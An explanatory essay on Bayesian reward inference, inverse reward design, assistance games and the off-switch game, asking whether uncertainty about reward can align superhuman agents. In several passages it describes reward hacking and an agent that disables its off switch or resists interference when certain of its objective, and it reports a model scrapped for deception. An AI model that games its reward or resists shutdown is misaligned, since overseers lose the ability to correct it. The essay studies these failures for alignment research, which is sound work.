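# Whether Bayesian reward inference can align agents far smarter than their designers

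## How an agent can treat its written reward as evidence

Bayesian reward inference is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial agents to do what their designers want. Ordinarily, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and the agent looks for whatever scores highest. An agent that infers its reward instead treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. It considers which goals might have led the designer to write that function, and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate how probable each goal is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave this idea its clearest form and provided a formula for interpreting the written reward.

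Supporters hope that an agent that treats its written reward as evidence will do less damage when that reward is wrong. Sceptics answer that people also have to write the assumptions behind the inference, and can get those wrong in the same way. Much of the argument concerns agents far more capable than their designers, because the designers would find it hardest to notice and correct a mistake in those agents.

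### A robot and its reward

The Berkeley paper explains the method with an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob, which has to cross open ground to reach a target. Rob's state here is the map square it stands on. When Rob takes an action, such as a step north, it lands in a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A trajectory is a whole run of states and actions. The reward function gives every trajectory a number, and Rob's planning software searches for the behaviour with the highest expected number. This set-up is a Markov decision process.

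Alice can't score every trajectory by hand, so she picks some features, which are measured properties of a situation such as the type of terrain, and gives each one a weight. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum w·φ, where φ lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains and w lists the weights. If each square of dirt counts −1 and each square of grass −3, a route over ten dirt squares scores −10 and a shortcut over four grass squares scores −12, so Rob takes the dirt route.

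The weights Alice types in are the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would capture what she wants, and nobody has written it down. Alice knows it only implicitly, in that she can usually tell a good route from a bad one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) describe the designer's job as turning intuition into a numerical description, which is difficult.

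Rob starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate reward before it looks at Alice's weights. The likelihood is the probability that Alice would have typed those weights if a given candidate were the true reward. Rob multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled products are the posterior, Rob's probabilities after seeing the weights.

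### Why written rewards fail outside the cases their author had in mind

Designers develop most reward functions by trial and error. They write a proxy, train an agent on it, and edit the proxy to fix any bad behavior they see. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a traffic control example in which a reward for high average speed can lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. A designer who sees this can fix it, but faults that go unnoticed stay in the reward.

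*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveller tuning a flight-shopping agent. She likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a weight of −1 per dollar, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a weight of −5 for stops, and the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She considers the job done, but she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights. The missing penalty makes no difference in the first batch of flights, where the agent wouldn't have chosen an overnight flight anyway, but in the next batch the agent buys a cheap overnight ticket.

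Testing in more environments would have caught this particular mistake. But a reward for a self-driving car tuned in clear weather may lack any instruction to slow down on a wet road, and designers would have to think of a great many kinds of weather, road and traffic. Ratner and colleagues add that tuning gets harder as the environments multiply, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one often breaks it in another.

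Thorough testing shows that a proxy reward produced acceptable behaviour in the tested situations. Its scores for everything else may be what the designer meant, or accidents of how she wrote it. Inverse reward design starts from this difference between tested and untested situations.

### Inverse reward design, step by step

When Alice designs a reward, she has the true reward vaguely in mind and pictures a training environment, the world she expects Rob to work in. She has some idea of how Rob would behave under each proxy she could write, and she looks for the one that would lead to the behaviour she likes best. Inverse reward design reverses this process. Rob knows which proxy she chose, the training environment, the range of proxies and the behaviour each would produce, and uses this to infer the true reward.

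For that it needs a link between what Alice wants and what she writes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that a proxy is likely to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. "Truly good" means good by the true reward, and behaviour anywhere else doesn't count. As a formula:

P(proxy | true w, training world) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

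If w is a candidate for the true weights, the probability that Alice writes a given proxy depends on how Rob would behave in the training world if it planned with that proxy. The probability is proportional to the exponential of β times that behaviour's score under w. The exponential turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so if one proxy leads to behaviour worth a point more than another's, Alice is e^β times as likely to write it.

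β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. When β is zero, she picks a proxy at random. When β is large, she almost always picks a proxy that produces the best behaviour available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same exponential rule from a model of a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β.

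The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and it hides a division. The probabilities of all the proxies Alice might have written have to add up to one, so the agent divides by a normalising constant:

Z(w) = the sum, over every proxy she could have written, of exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that proxy produces)

(With a continuous range of proxies the sum becomes an integral.) Z(w) differs from one candidate w to the next, so the agent can't leave it out. Without it, a candidate that gave high scores to every possible trajectory would look like an excellent explanation of whatever Alice wrote. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood around:

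P(true w | proxy, training world) ∝ [exp(β × expected true reward of the proxy's behaviour) / Z(w)] × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, and the left-hand side is the posterior.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. In Alice's training garden, Rob can reach the target by a path of ten dirt squares or by cutting across four squares of lawn. The penalty for each dirt square is 1 point. The true penalty for each grass square is 1, 3 or 5 points, and Rob initially considers these equally likely. Alice can type any of the three numbers as her proxy. Rob cuts across the lawn if she types 1 and keeps to the path if she types 3 or 5. She types 3. The table gives Rob's posterior for different values of β.

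| β | Grass truly costs 1 | Grass truly costs 3 | Grass truly costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 25.2% | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| very large | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The more competent Rob takes Alice to be, the surer it becomes that she minds about the grass. But it never settles on 3, the number she typed, because penalties of 3 and 5 lead to the same walk in the training garden, so her choice gives Rob little evidence for one over the other. At moderate β, Rob even finds 5 slightly more likely than 3, because someone who hates trampled grass that much would lose more by typing 1 and is less likely to do so by mistake.

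In a second garden, the lawn is still four squares across, but the path is sixteen squares long. If Rob takes Alice's proxy literally, it crosses the grass, which costs 12 against 16 for the path. If grass truly costs 5 per square, crossing the lawn costs 20, and Rob should have kept to the path. An agent with the posterior in the table has a reason to hesitate that a literal agent lacks. The same reasoning applies to terrain that was missing from training, such as the lava in the Berkeley group's test maps.

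What Rob learns also depends on which other proxies Alice could have typed. If she could not have typed 1, every remaining option would send Rob down the path. Each would have probability one half whatever the truth, so the posterior would equal the prior and Rob would learn nothing from the same keystroke. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some aren't, because a speaker who meant "all" could have said "all".

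Z(w) is much harder to compute in real problems, because each term requires the agent to solve a planning problem and there may be infinitely many terms. Programmers therefore estimate the sum from a sample of proxies.

The formula can also combine several proxies. Ratner and colleagues had designers write a separate reward for each training environment, then multiplied the likelihoods together, treating each reward as evidence about one true reward. This assumes that the proxies are independent of each other given the true reward. In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, people finished in about half the time it took to write a single reward for all the environments, and the results lost 69.8% less reward in new environments on average. In the grid worlds, however, the researchers helped people by showing them the ideal route and asking them to find weights that would produce it.

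### What people still have to supply

The agent does the arithmetic, but people write three of the ingredients by hand.

The first is the reward space, the set of candidate true rewards that the agent can consider. The choice of features usually determines it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues give the example of terrain recorded as red, green and blue colour values. Alice's wishes about grass and dirt are unlikely to match any weighted sum of these values, so no candidate would approximate the true reward well. The reward space can be richer than the set of proxies. In simulations, Mindermann and colleagues asked only about simple weighted sums and still recovered a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms, where one feature changes the value of another. They could do this because the reward space already included those terms.

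The method also needs a prior over that space. The garden example used an even split, which is still a choice, even though it looks harmless. The Berkeley paper concedes that the method can't be expected to do well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

The designer model is the third ingredient and has the most parts. It includes β, the proxies Alice might have written, the training environment she had in mind, her expectations of how Rob would act, and an assumption about how she errs. In the formula, her errors are random, and serious errors are less likely than minor ones. But a real designer may repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues identified such systematic bias as a topic for future work, along with experiments on how people actually err.

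### Evidence from behaviour, and assistance games

A written reward is only one kind of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an expert driver. The states are the car's positions, the actions are the control signals, and the likelihood is the probability that a driver with a given reward function would take the recorded actions. In the usual model, the driver mostly chooses the best action, with some random noise. Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes the driver's values directly, so a model can predict the driving well but still be wrong about the values.

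Inverse reward design is mathematically close to inverse reinforcement learning. One of the approximations in the Berkeley paper replaces Z(w) with the corresponding quantity from inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out how it would behave in the training world under the proxy, treats that behavior as β demonstrations by an expert, and infers the reward from them. Jeon and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback with one formula. They model a demonstration, a comparison between two trajectories, a shove to the robot's arm and a press of the off switch each as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to choose options that score well on the true reward. But the set is often implicit, so when someone shows a robot how to do a task, the programmer has to guess what else that person could have shown it.

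In both methods the agent interprets evidence that someone has already produced. An assistance game also models the person's side of the exchange. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game played by a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players know the prior, see what the other does, and are scored by that same reward function. So if the robot learns that the human wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her rather than wanting coffee for itself.

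Because the human gains when the robot learns, she has a reason to teach it. In the 2016 paper's example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working for herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as ordinary expert behaviour would learn only that she prefers paperclips. If it had started with an even spread over her possible preferences, it would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that treats her choice as teaching can conclude that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

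The robot learns the right thing only because it has a correct model of how the human chooses what to show it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that how the robot should update its probabilities depends on the human's entire policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, as well as on the action she took. An assistance game gives the human a better way to communicate what she wants, but it still needs a prior, a reward space and a model of her.

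### What "far smarter than its designers" changes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines superintelligent systems as systems more capable than humans across virtually all domains. Such ability matters for reward inference because the agent finds options that its designers did not foresee and cannot easily judge. Rob in the garden is far from this, since Alice can list both routes and see at a glance which is better.

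An agent can reach this point in one field well before it does in others. Mathematics is already close. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. His outline of the argument made no sense to experts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, but computers checked all 17 million lines of the proof, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. No comparable tool can check whether a plan is good for the people it affects.

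Unforeseen options are also the reason for wanting such an agent. As Marklund and colleagues observe, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. Such a reward scores only the outcome, so a capable enough agent may find means that nobody would accept. An agent needs competence to do serious harm. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. They accept that most recorded cases of agents exploiting flaws in their rewards have been benign. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed outcome-based reward leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about the true reward.

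Their theorem covers rewards learned from data as well as rewards written by hand. It isn't obvious that it also covers an agent that keeps a full posterior over reward functions. It does seem to cover an agent that averages its posterior into a single reward function and maximises that, since maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function.

Both parts of the definition are relevant to Alice's formula. The likelihood scores behaviour only in the training world, so it provides no direct evidence about options that never came up there. A β above zero assumes that she can tell, at least roughly, which proxies lead to behaviour she would approve of if fully informed. The people in Ratner's grid worlds, who could see the ideal route, could do that. But a designer who can't follow what her agent is doing may choose a proxy because its results look good to her,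 and the formula has no term for results that look better than they are.

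## The case for building agents that are uncertain about their reward

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the inverse reward design paper, has made the broadest case for agents that are uncertain about their reward. He argues against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this model a mistake, despite its successes. Researchers took it from a sensible account of human rationality, in which people act rationally if they choose actions likely to achieve their objectives. But machines, unlike humans, get their objectives from other people, who may state them badly.

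A badly stated objective does little harm in a chess program or a laboratory robot, which can't do much besides its task, but it does more harm when a machine has more options. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A more capable machine also has more ways to protect a bad objective. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. It needs no survival instinct to do this, because a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. If the robot is certain that its objective is correct, it will calculate that anyone who stops it is making things worse.

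In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles to replace the standard model: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. He counts commands, requests, choices and even inaction as behaviour. The standard model still applies as a special case, for tasks where people can state the whole objective.

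In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) looks for a mathematical problem whose solution would please people no matter how well a machine solved it. Maximising a fixed objective doesn't qualify, because a better solver exploits any error in the objective more fully. He proposes the assistance game, in which the machine scores well only if the human does. A more capable machine should be better at both working out what the human wants and achieving it.

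Uncertainty makes no difference to an agent that plans with the mean reward function and can't learn more about the reward. Proponents can make uncertainty affect the agent's behavior in two ways. They can have the agent plan cautiously, so that it chooses a slow route over one that might be disastrous, or they can give it a chance to learn more about the reward before it acts.

### Caution in Lavaland

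In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley tested cautious planning in a simulation that was very small even then. They put a robot in a grid world called Lavaland. Under the true reward, it should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

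"Inverse Reward Design" compared a literal agent, which planned with the proxy reward as written, with agents that used the paper's method to infer a posterior over rewards. These agents sampled candidate rewards from the posterior and looked for a route that scored well even under the candidate that gave it the lowest score. The two versions of these agents differed only in how they approximated the normalising constant Z(w).

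The researchers ran four versions of the test. In the simplest, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. Since the training map contained no lava, the proxy reward gave no evidence about it. The posterior still included reward functions that penalised lava heavily, so a cautious planner went around it.

Another version imitated reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every square in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal agent might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. An inferring agent had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it went to the square that both sensors read as the target.

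A designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to give her robot a lava indicator. In the remaining two versions, the researchers took the indicators away. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, which the simulation drew at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The researchers chose scores of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and left lava out. They then built the proxy in one of two ways:

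- **From raw observations.** They took 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares and fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to the chosen scores.
- **From classifier features.** They trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the scores to the labels.

With terrain indicators, the inferring agents reliably avoided the lava that the literal agent entered. The results were much the same with raw observations, although nothing in the robot's input was labelled "lava". For example, dirt, grass and target squares might all read close to zero on one of the 50 numbers. The weight on that number would then make almost no difference in training, so the posterior would still allow a wide range of values for it. If lava reads high on the same number, it will score very well under some candidate rewards and very badly under others, so a cautious planner will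 avoid it.

All the agents did much worse with classifier features. The classifier had no label for lava, so it gave each lava square another label, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one of them a target. That was enough to attract the literal agent. The inferring agents had to explain behaviour planned on the labelled map using weighted sums of the raw numbers, and no simple weighted sum reproduces a classifier's labels. They had to find a reward that explained the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Finding a matching reward was much easier when the proxy was itself a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

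Lavaland is good evidence that the formula can produce caution about something the designer forgot. It is much weaker evidence about whether the formula describes real designers, since nobody in the experiments was trying to design a reward. In the versions with indicators, the researchers picked the proxies at random, and in the others they set the scores themselves. The rewards were all linear, and the agent could solve each planning problem outright. The robot also had no information that lava was dangerous. It avoided lava because the posterior left its value uncertain, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. They expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

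### Why an uncertain agent leaves its off switch alone

An agent that can ask a question also needs a reason to wait for the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a single decision. Rob is considering an action worth U to Alice, but doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. Rob can act immediately without consulting Alice, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell Alice its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the off switch.

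If Rob acts at once, the expected value is E[U], the average of U over Rob's beliefs. Without consulting Alice, then, the best it can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. Now suppose that it waits, and that Alice is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. She gets U when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad, so in every case she gets the larger of the two, max(U, 0). The expected value of waiting is the average of that:

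E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either. If Rob assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose, for instance, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Rob's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
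|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell Alice and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 4 points on average, because Alice's veto prevents a 10-point loss four times in ten. Rob would lose those 4 points if it disabled the switch. It also has no reason to switch itself off, since that would give up the 6 points it can expect from waiting.

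Rob doesn't have to be very unsure for asking to be worthwhile. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from *Human Compatible* in which Rob wonders whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, she approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Neth then shifts the range to between −10 and 90, which makes Rob 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 against 40 for booking at once.

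A Rob that is certain of an action's value has no margin for Alice's mistakes. Say it is sure that the action is worth +10, and thinks there is one chance in twenty that Alice will press the switch by mistake. Waiting is then worth 9.5 and acting 10, so Rob does better by disabling the switch. It would lose nothing by waiting only if it believed Alice was perfectly rational. Rob may be wrong about the action, and Alice may have a good reason for pressing the switch, but Bayes' rule can't change a probability of one, so Rob won't treat anything she does as evidence against the action.

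Alice's use of the switch also has to depend on what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, Rob would learn nothing about whether its plan is good, and waiting would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard value-of-information result that a free observation never makes a decision worse on average. Alice's decision is such an observation, because Rob learns from it whether U is positive or negative.

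"The Off-Switch Game" advises against making Rob as uncertain as possible. It models a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has never met, where the robot gets a noisy reading of what the customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing which action to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from. So the designer has to get the amount of uncertainty roughly right, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one isn't much use.

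The theorem covers one decision by one robot, with a human who never errs and is the robot's only source of information about the reward. The incentive to wait can disappear if, for example, the human makes too many mistakes or the robot might mishear her. The theorem is still a strong reply to the coffee argument, because it shows that an agent can plan well, choose actions by their consequences and still have an incentive to keep its off switch working, without any special rule about shutdown.

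### Asking first and leaving things alone

Russell expects the same reasoning to produce other kinds of good behaviour. His *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) lists an incentive to ask questions among the properties of optimal play in an assistance game. Another is restraint, because a machine that doesn't know whether people care about some part of the world will generally do best to leave it as it is. A machine that knows nothing about someone's preferences can still help by giving her more options. Under certain assumptions about the prior, a robot that solves an assistance game is, on average, at least as good for the human as having no robot.

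Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an agent needs incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities allow some things to matter so much that no amount of a lesser good can make up for them.

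Russell hasn't claimed that any of this is ready for use. In his 2024 talk he said assistance games were still some distance from replacing products such as ChatGPT, and that researchers needed to understand much better how real people depart from rationality. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he described his work as a way of building systems that are "happy to be turned off". He disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who see no way to make a superintelligent system safe. Russell thinks it can be done, but only by a long and narrow path that the industry isn't following.

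In October 2026, Stuart Russell gave an interview that ran under The Information's headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell's comments, as described in the Ukrainian news report *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (InternetUA, 2026), are consistent with what he has argued since *Human Compatible*, though they might look like a retreat. He said developers cannot build a machine that matches people perfectly and knows exactly what they want, and he rejected the idea that they can align a system once and then leave it to run. His alternative to both is an agent that stays uncertain about what people want. He has never relied on that uncertainty alone, though, and in the same interview he called for governments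 to certify AI models before release, as they do airliners.

### What a prior has to get right

The most general argument for uncertain agents is that a designer has less to get right in a prior than in a written reward. A written reward has to be right everywhere the agent might go, because a capable planner searches for whatever scores highest, and a single wrong score can decide what it does. That score stays wrong however often Alice objects. A prior only has to give the true reward a reasonable share of the probability. Evidence can still correct it if it is vague about lava, or even if it favors the wrong reward for lava.

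Suppose Rob starts out 99% sure of a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 1%. If each new piece of evidence is twice as likely under the true reward as under the wrong one, each piece doubles the odds of the true reward. After seven pieces, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, and Rob thinks the true reward is slightly more likely than not. After fourteen, it is more than 99% sure of the true reward, so the evidence has corrected a serious mistake in the designer's prior.

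The prior can be useful even before the evidence arrives. If a plan scores at least 5 under every reward that Rob still considers possible, and the true reward is one of them, then the plan is worth at least 5, even if Rob doesn't know which reward is the true one. Proponents therefore reject the claim that a prior is just another reward function that someone has to write without mistakes. Many different priors would lead Rob to the same safe behaviour, whereas two written rewards that disagree about lava can lead it to opposite behaviour.

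The argument depends on several assumptions. The true reward, or something close to it, must be in the reward space, because a candidate that starts at probability zero stays there whatever Rob sees. There must be evidence that distinguishes the candidates, which the Lavaland training map could not provide for lava. The designer model must be accurate enough that the evidence favours the true reward. If Alice's actions are more likely under the wrong reward than Rob's model assumes, the same doubling can favour the wrong reward. Rob must also keep listening as long as it has something to learn. And Alice must be able to recognise a bad plan when Rob shows her one, even if Rob understands the plan far better than she does.

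## The case that uncertainty only moves the specification problem up a level

Somebody has to make those assumptions hold, usually before the agent has seen any evidence. Sceptics think this person is in much the same position as Alice when she typed her reward. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander says that designers have "kicked the can up a meta-level". They wanted to avoid having to write down people's preferences correctly at the first attempt, but now they have to do the same with the rules for working out those preferences.

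The argument is easier to assess with its premises numbered:

1. Designers can't write the true reward by hand without serious mistakes.
2. An agent can infer the true reward only with a prior, a reward space and a designer model.
3. People write all three by hand.
4. A serious mistake in any one of them can leave the agent pursuing a wrong reward, however much evidence it sees.
5. People are no better at writing these three things than they are at writing rewards.
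6. So an agent that infers its reward can go wrong for the same reason as a literal agent, and about as easily.

Russell and his co-authors start from premise 1, do not dispute premises 2 and 3, and reject premise 5. Premise 4 is partly mathematical, and the details differ for each ingredient.

An obvious way out is to make the agent uncertain about its prior as well. Suppose Rob has several priors and gives each a probability. For any candidate reward w, the average over those priors is

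P(w) = the sum, over every prior k, of P(k) × P_k(w)

which is just another prior. If every P_k gives the true reward a probability of zero, so does the average. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a parallel point about people's values. One might hope to settle conflicts between values by asking how people want such conflicts settled, but those wishes are values too, and they conflict as well. Somebody eventually has to stop and choose.

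### A prior that gives the truth no weight

In the garden example, Rob considered three possible penalties for a square of grass: 1, 3 and 5. Suppose Alice has just reseeded the lawn and the true penalty is 9. Rob now comes to a garden where it can cross four squares of lawn or take a path of 24 dirt squares, which cost 1 each.

| Penalty per grass square | Cost of crossing | Cost of the path | Gain from crossing |
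|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 9 (true, but missing from the prior) | 36 | 24 | −12 |

All three of Rob's candidates favour crossing. Cautious planning doesn't help, because crossing comes out ahead by 4 points even under the worst candidate. Rob also gains nothing by asking, since asking helps only when the action might be bad for Alice, and none of the candidates allows for that. If Rob thinks she occasionally says no by mistake, it expects to lose by asking. If she runs out shouting, Rob can treat this as a mistake or as evidence that the penalty is 5, and at 5 it should still cross. Caution, asking and learning from objections all rely on the same list of candidates, so a single omission from that list can make all three fail.

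A designer could avoid this particular omission by allowing a wider range of penalties. In principle she could include every reward function that a computer program can calculate by using a Solomonoff prior, which gives less probability to those that need longer programs. Fairly little evidence can make up for a longer program. If the true reward needs a program 100 bits longer than some rival's, it starts out about 2^100 times less probable, but a hundred pieces of evidence that each favour it by two to one would make the two about equally probable. However, no computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior exactly. The prior also doesn't specify how likely Alice would be to act as she does under each reward, so somebody still has to write the designer model.

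Experiments with uncertain agents often avoid the problem by giving the agent a prior that fits the human's preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes left the decision to the human, while a robot that kept only a best estimate never did. But the researchers drew the human's tastes from the same broad family of functions that the robot used as its prior. Their theory also assumes that both the human and the robot know the prior, which they say is unlikely in real applications.

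### A reward space that cannot express the truth

Changing the probabilities can't help if no candidate reward matches what Alice wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted with their example of terrain recorded as colour values. In their maps, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and on a screen yellow is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, a pure yellow square must score as much as a pure red square plus a pure green square. Alice wants targets to score well and both grass and lava to score badly, but no set of weights can do that. If a target scores +10, grass or lava must score at least +5.

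Rob would still produce a posterior whose probabilities add up to one, so nothing in the calculation would show that every candidate was wrong. A programmer who noticed the problem could add a fourth feature, red multiplied by green, which is zero for grass and lava but not for targets. The problem is easy to notice on a map with four colours, but it would be much harder to notice if the features described a hospital or a power grid.

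Spizzirri thinks the reward space leaves out something more basic than a feature, the possibility that a person's values don't rank every pair of outcomes. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values have no common measure. If he was right, people's values leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and no reward function describes those values completely. An agent in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but every candidate it considers is a utility function, which scores outcomes as a reward function does. It therefore assigns zero probability to the person having none, and will go on fitting a function to someone who may not have one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises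 the same worry, that utility functions neglect values which can't be compared.

Benavoli and colleagues offer a partial answer. In one version of their off-switch game, the human has several utilities at once, and one option is better than another only if it is better on all of them. If she chooses rationally and the robot is uncertain, the robot can do no better than leave the decision to her. If she makes mistakes, whether deferring is best depends on the case. They expect a robot that has to learn several utilities to be less certain, and so to defer more often.

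Spizzirri replies to this kind of proposal that the agent must still choose one action, and that choosing requires a hidden weighting of the values, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. This reply has less force against assistance games, where designers want the human to decide, though people couldn't rule on every choice of a fast and busy agent. The objection is right about the usual reward space. It doesn't show that designers must use that space, but if they enlarge it, they have to decide how many utilities a person may have and what counts as better overall. Spizzirri also accepts that assistance games improve on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and that a fixed specification is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor.

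### A designer model that misreads the evidence

An agent can misinterpret the evidence even when the true reward function is among its hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that they had modelled the designer's errors as independent, but later studies of reward design have found that designers tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers wrote rewards for self-driving cars. In all eight publications that explained the process, the researchers had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced driving that satisfied them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed experts designing rewards this way. The experts' rewards tended to overfit to the learning algorithm used to test them. The experts also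 judged each action in each situation separately, although learning algorithms maximise the total reward over a whole run.

Overfitting alone can mislead Rob in the original garden, where the path is ten squares long and the lawn is four. Suppose Alice tests her rewards with a crude learning program that never discovers the shortcut across the grass. She sets a penalty of 1 per square of grass, sees the program keep to the path, and leaves the penalty there. Rob's designer model assumes she expected a competent planner, which would cross the lawn at that penalty, so Rob concludes that she doesn't mind. With β at 0.5 and an even prior, Rob becomes 85% sure that the true penalty is 1, and the probability it assigns to a penalty of 5 falls from 33% to 0.3%. If the true penalty is 5, Rob has applied Bayes' rule correctly and is further from the truth than when it started. More rewards tuned with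 the same program would make it more confident in the wrong penalty.

The designer is also getting harder to identify. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes the rewards. The model proposes several, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful reward. In one run with eight rewards, the policy trained on the best one got a simulated robot arm to press a button 89% of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded.

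This looks a little like Alice's formula, since rewards that lead to better behaviour are more likely to survive, but "better" here often means a higher benchmark score. Two of the paper's authors rated 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine got more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. An agent using the formula would assume somebody chose this reward because they approved of the result, and would count the choice as evidence that people want to be scratched this way.

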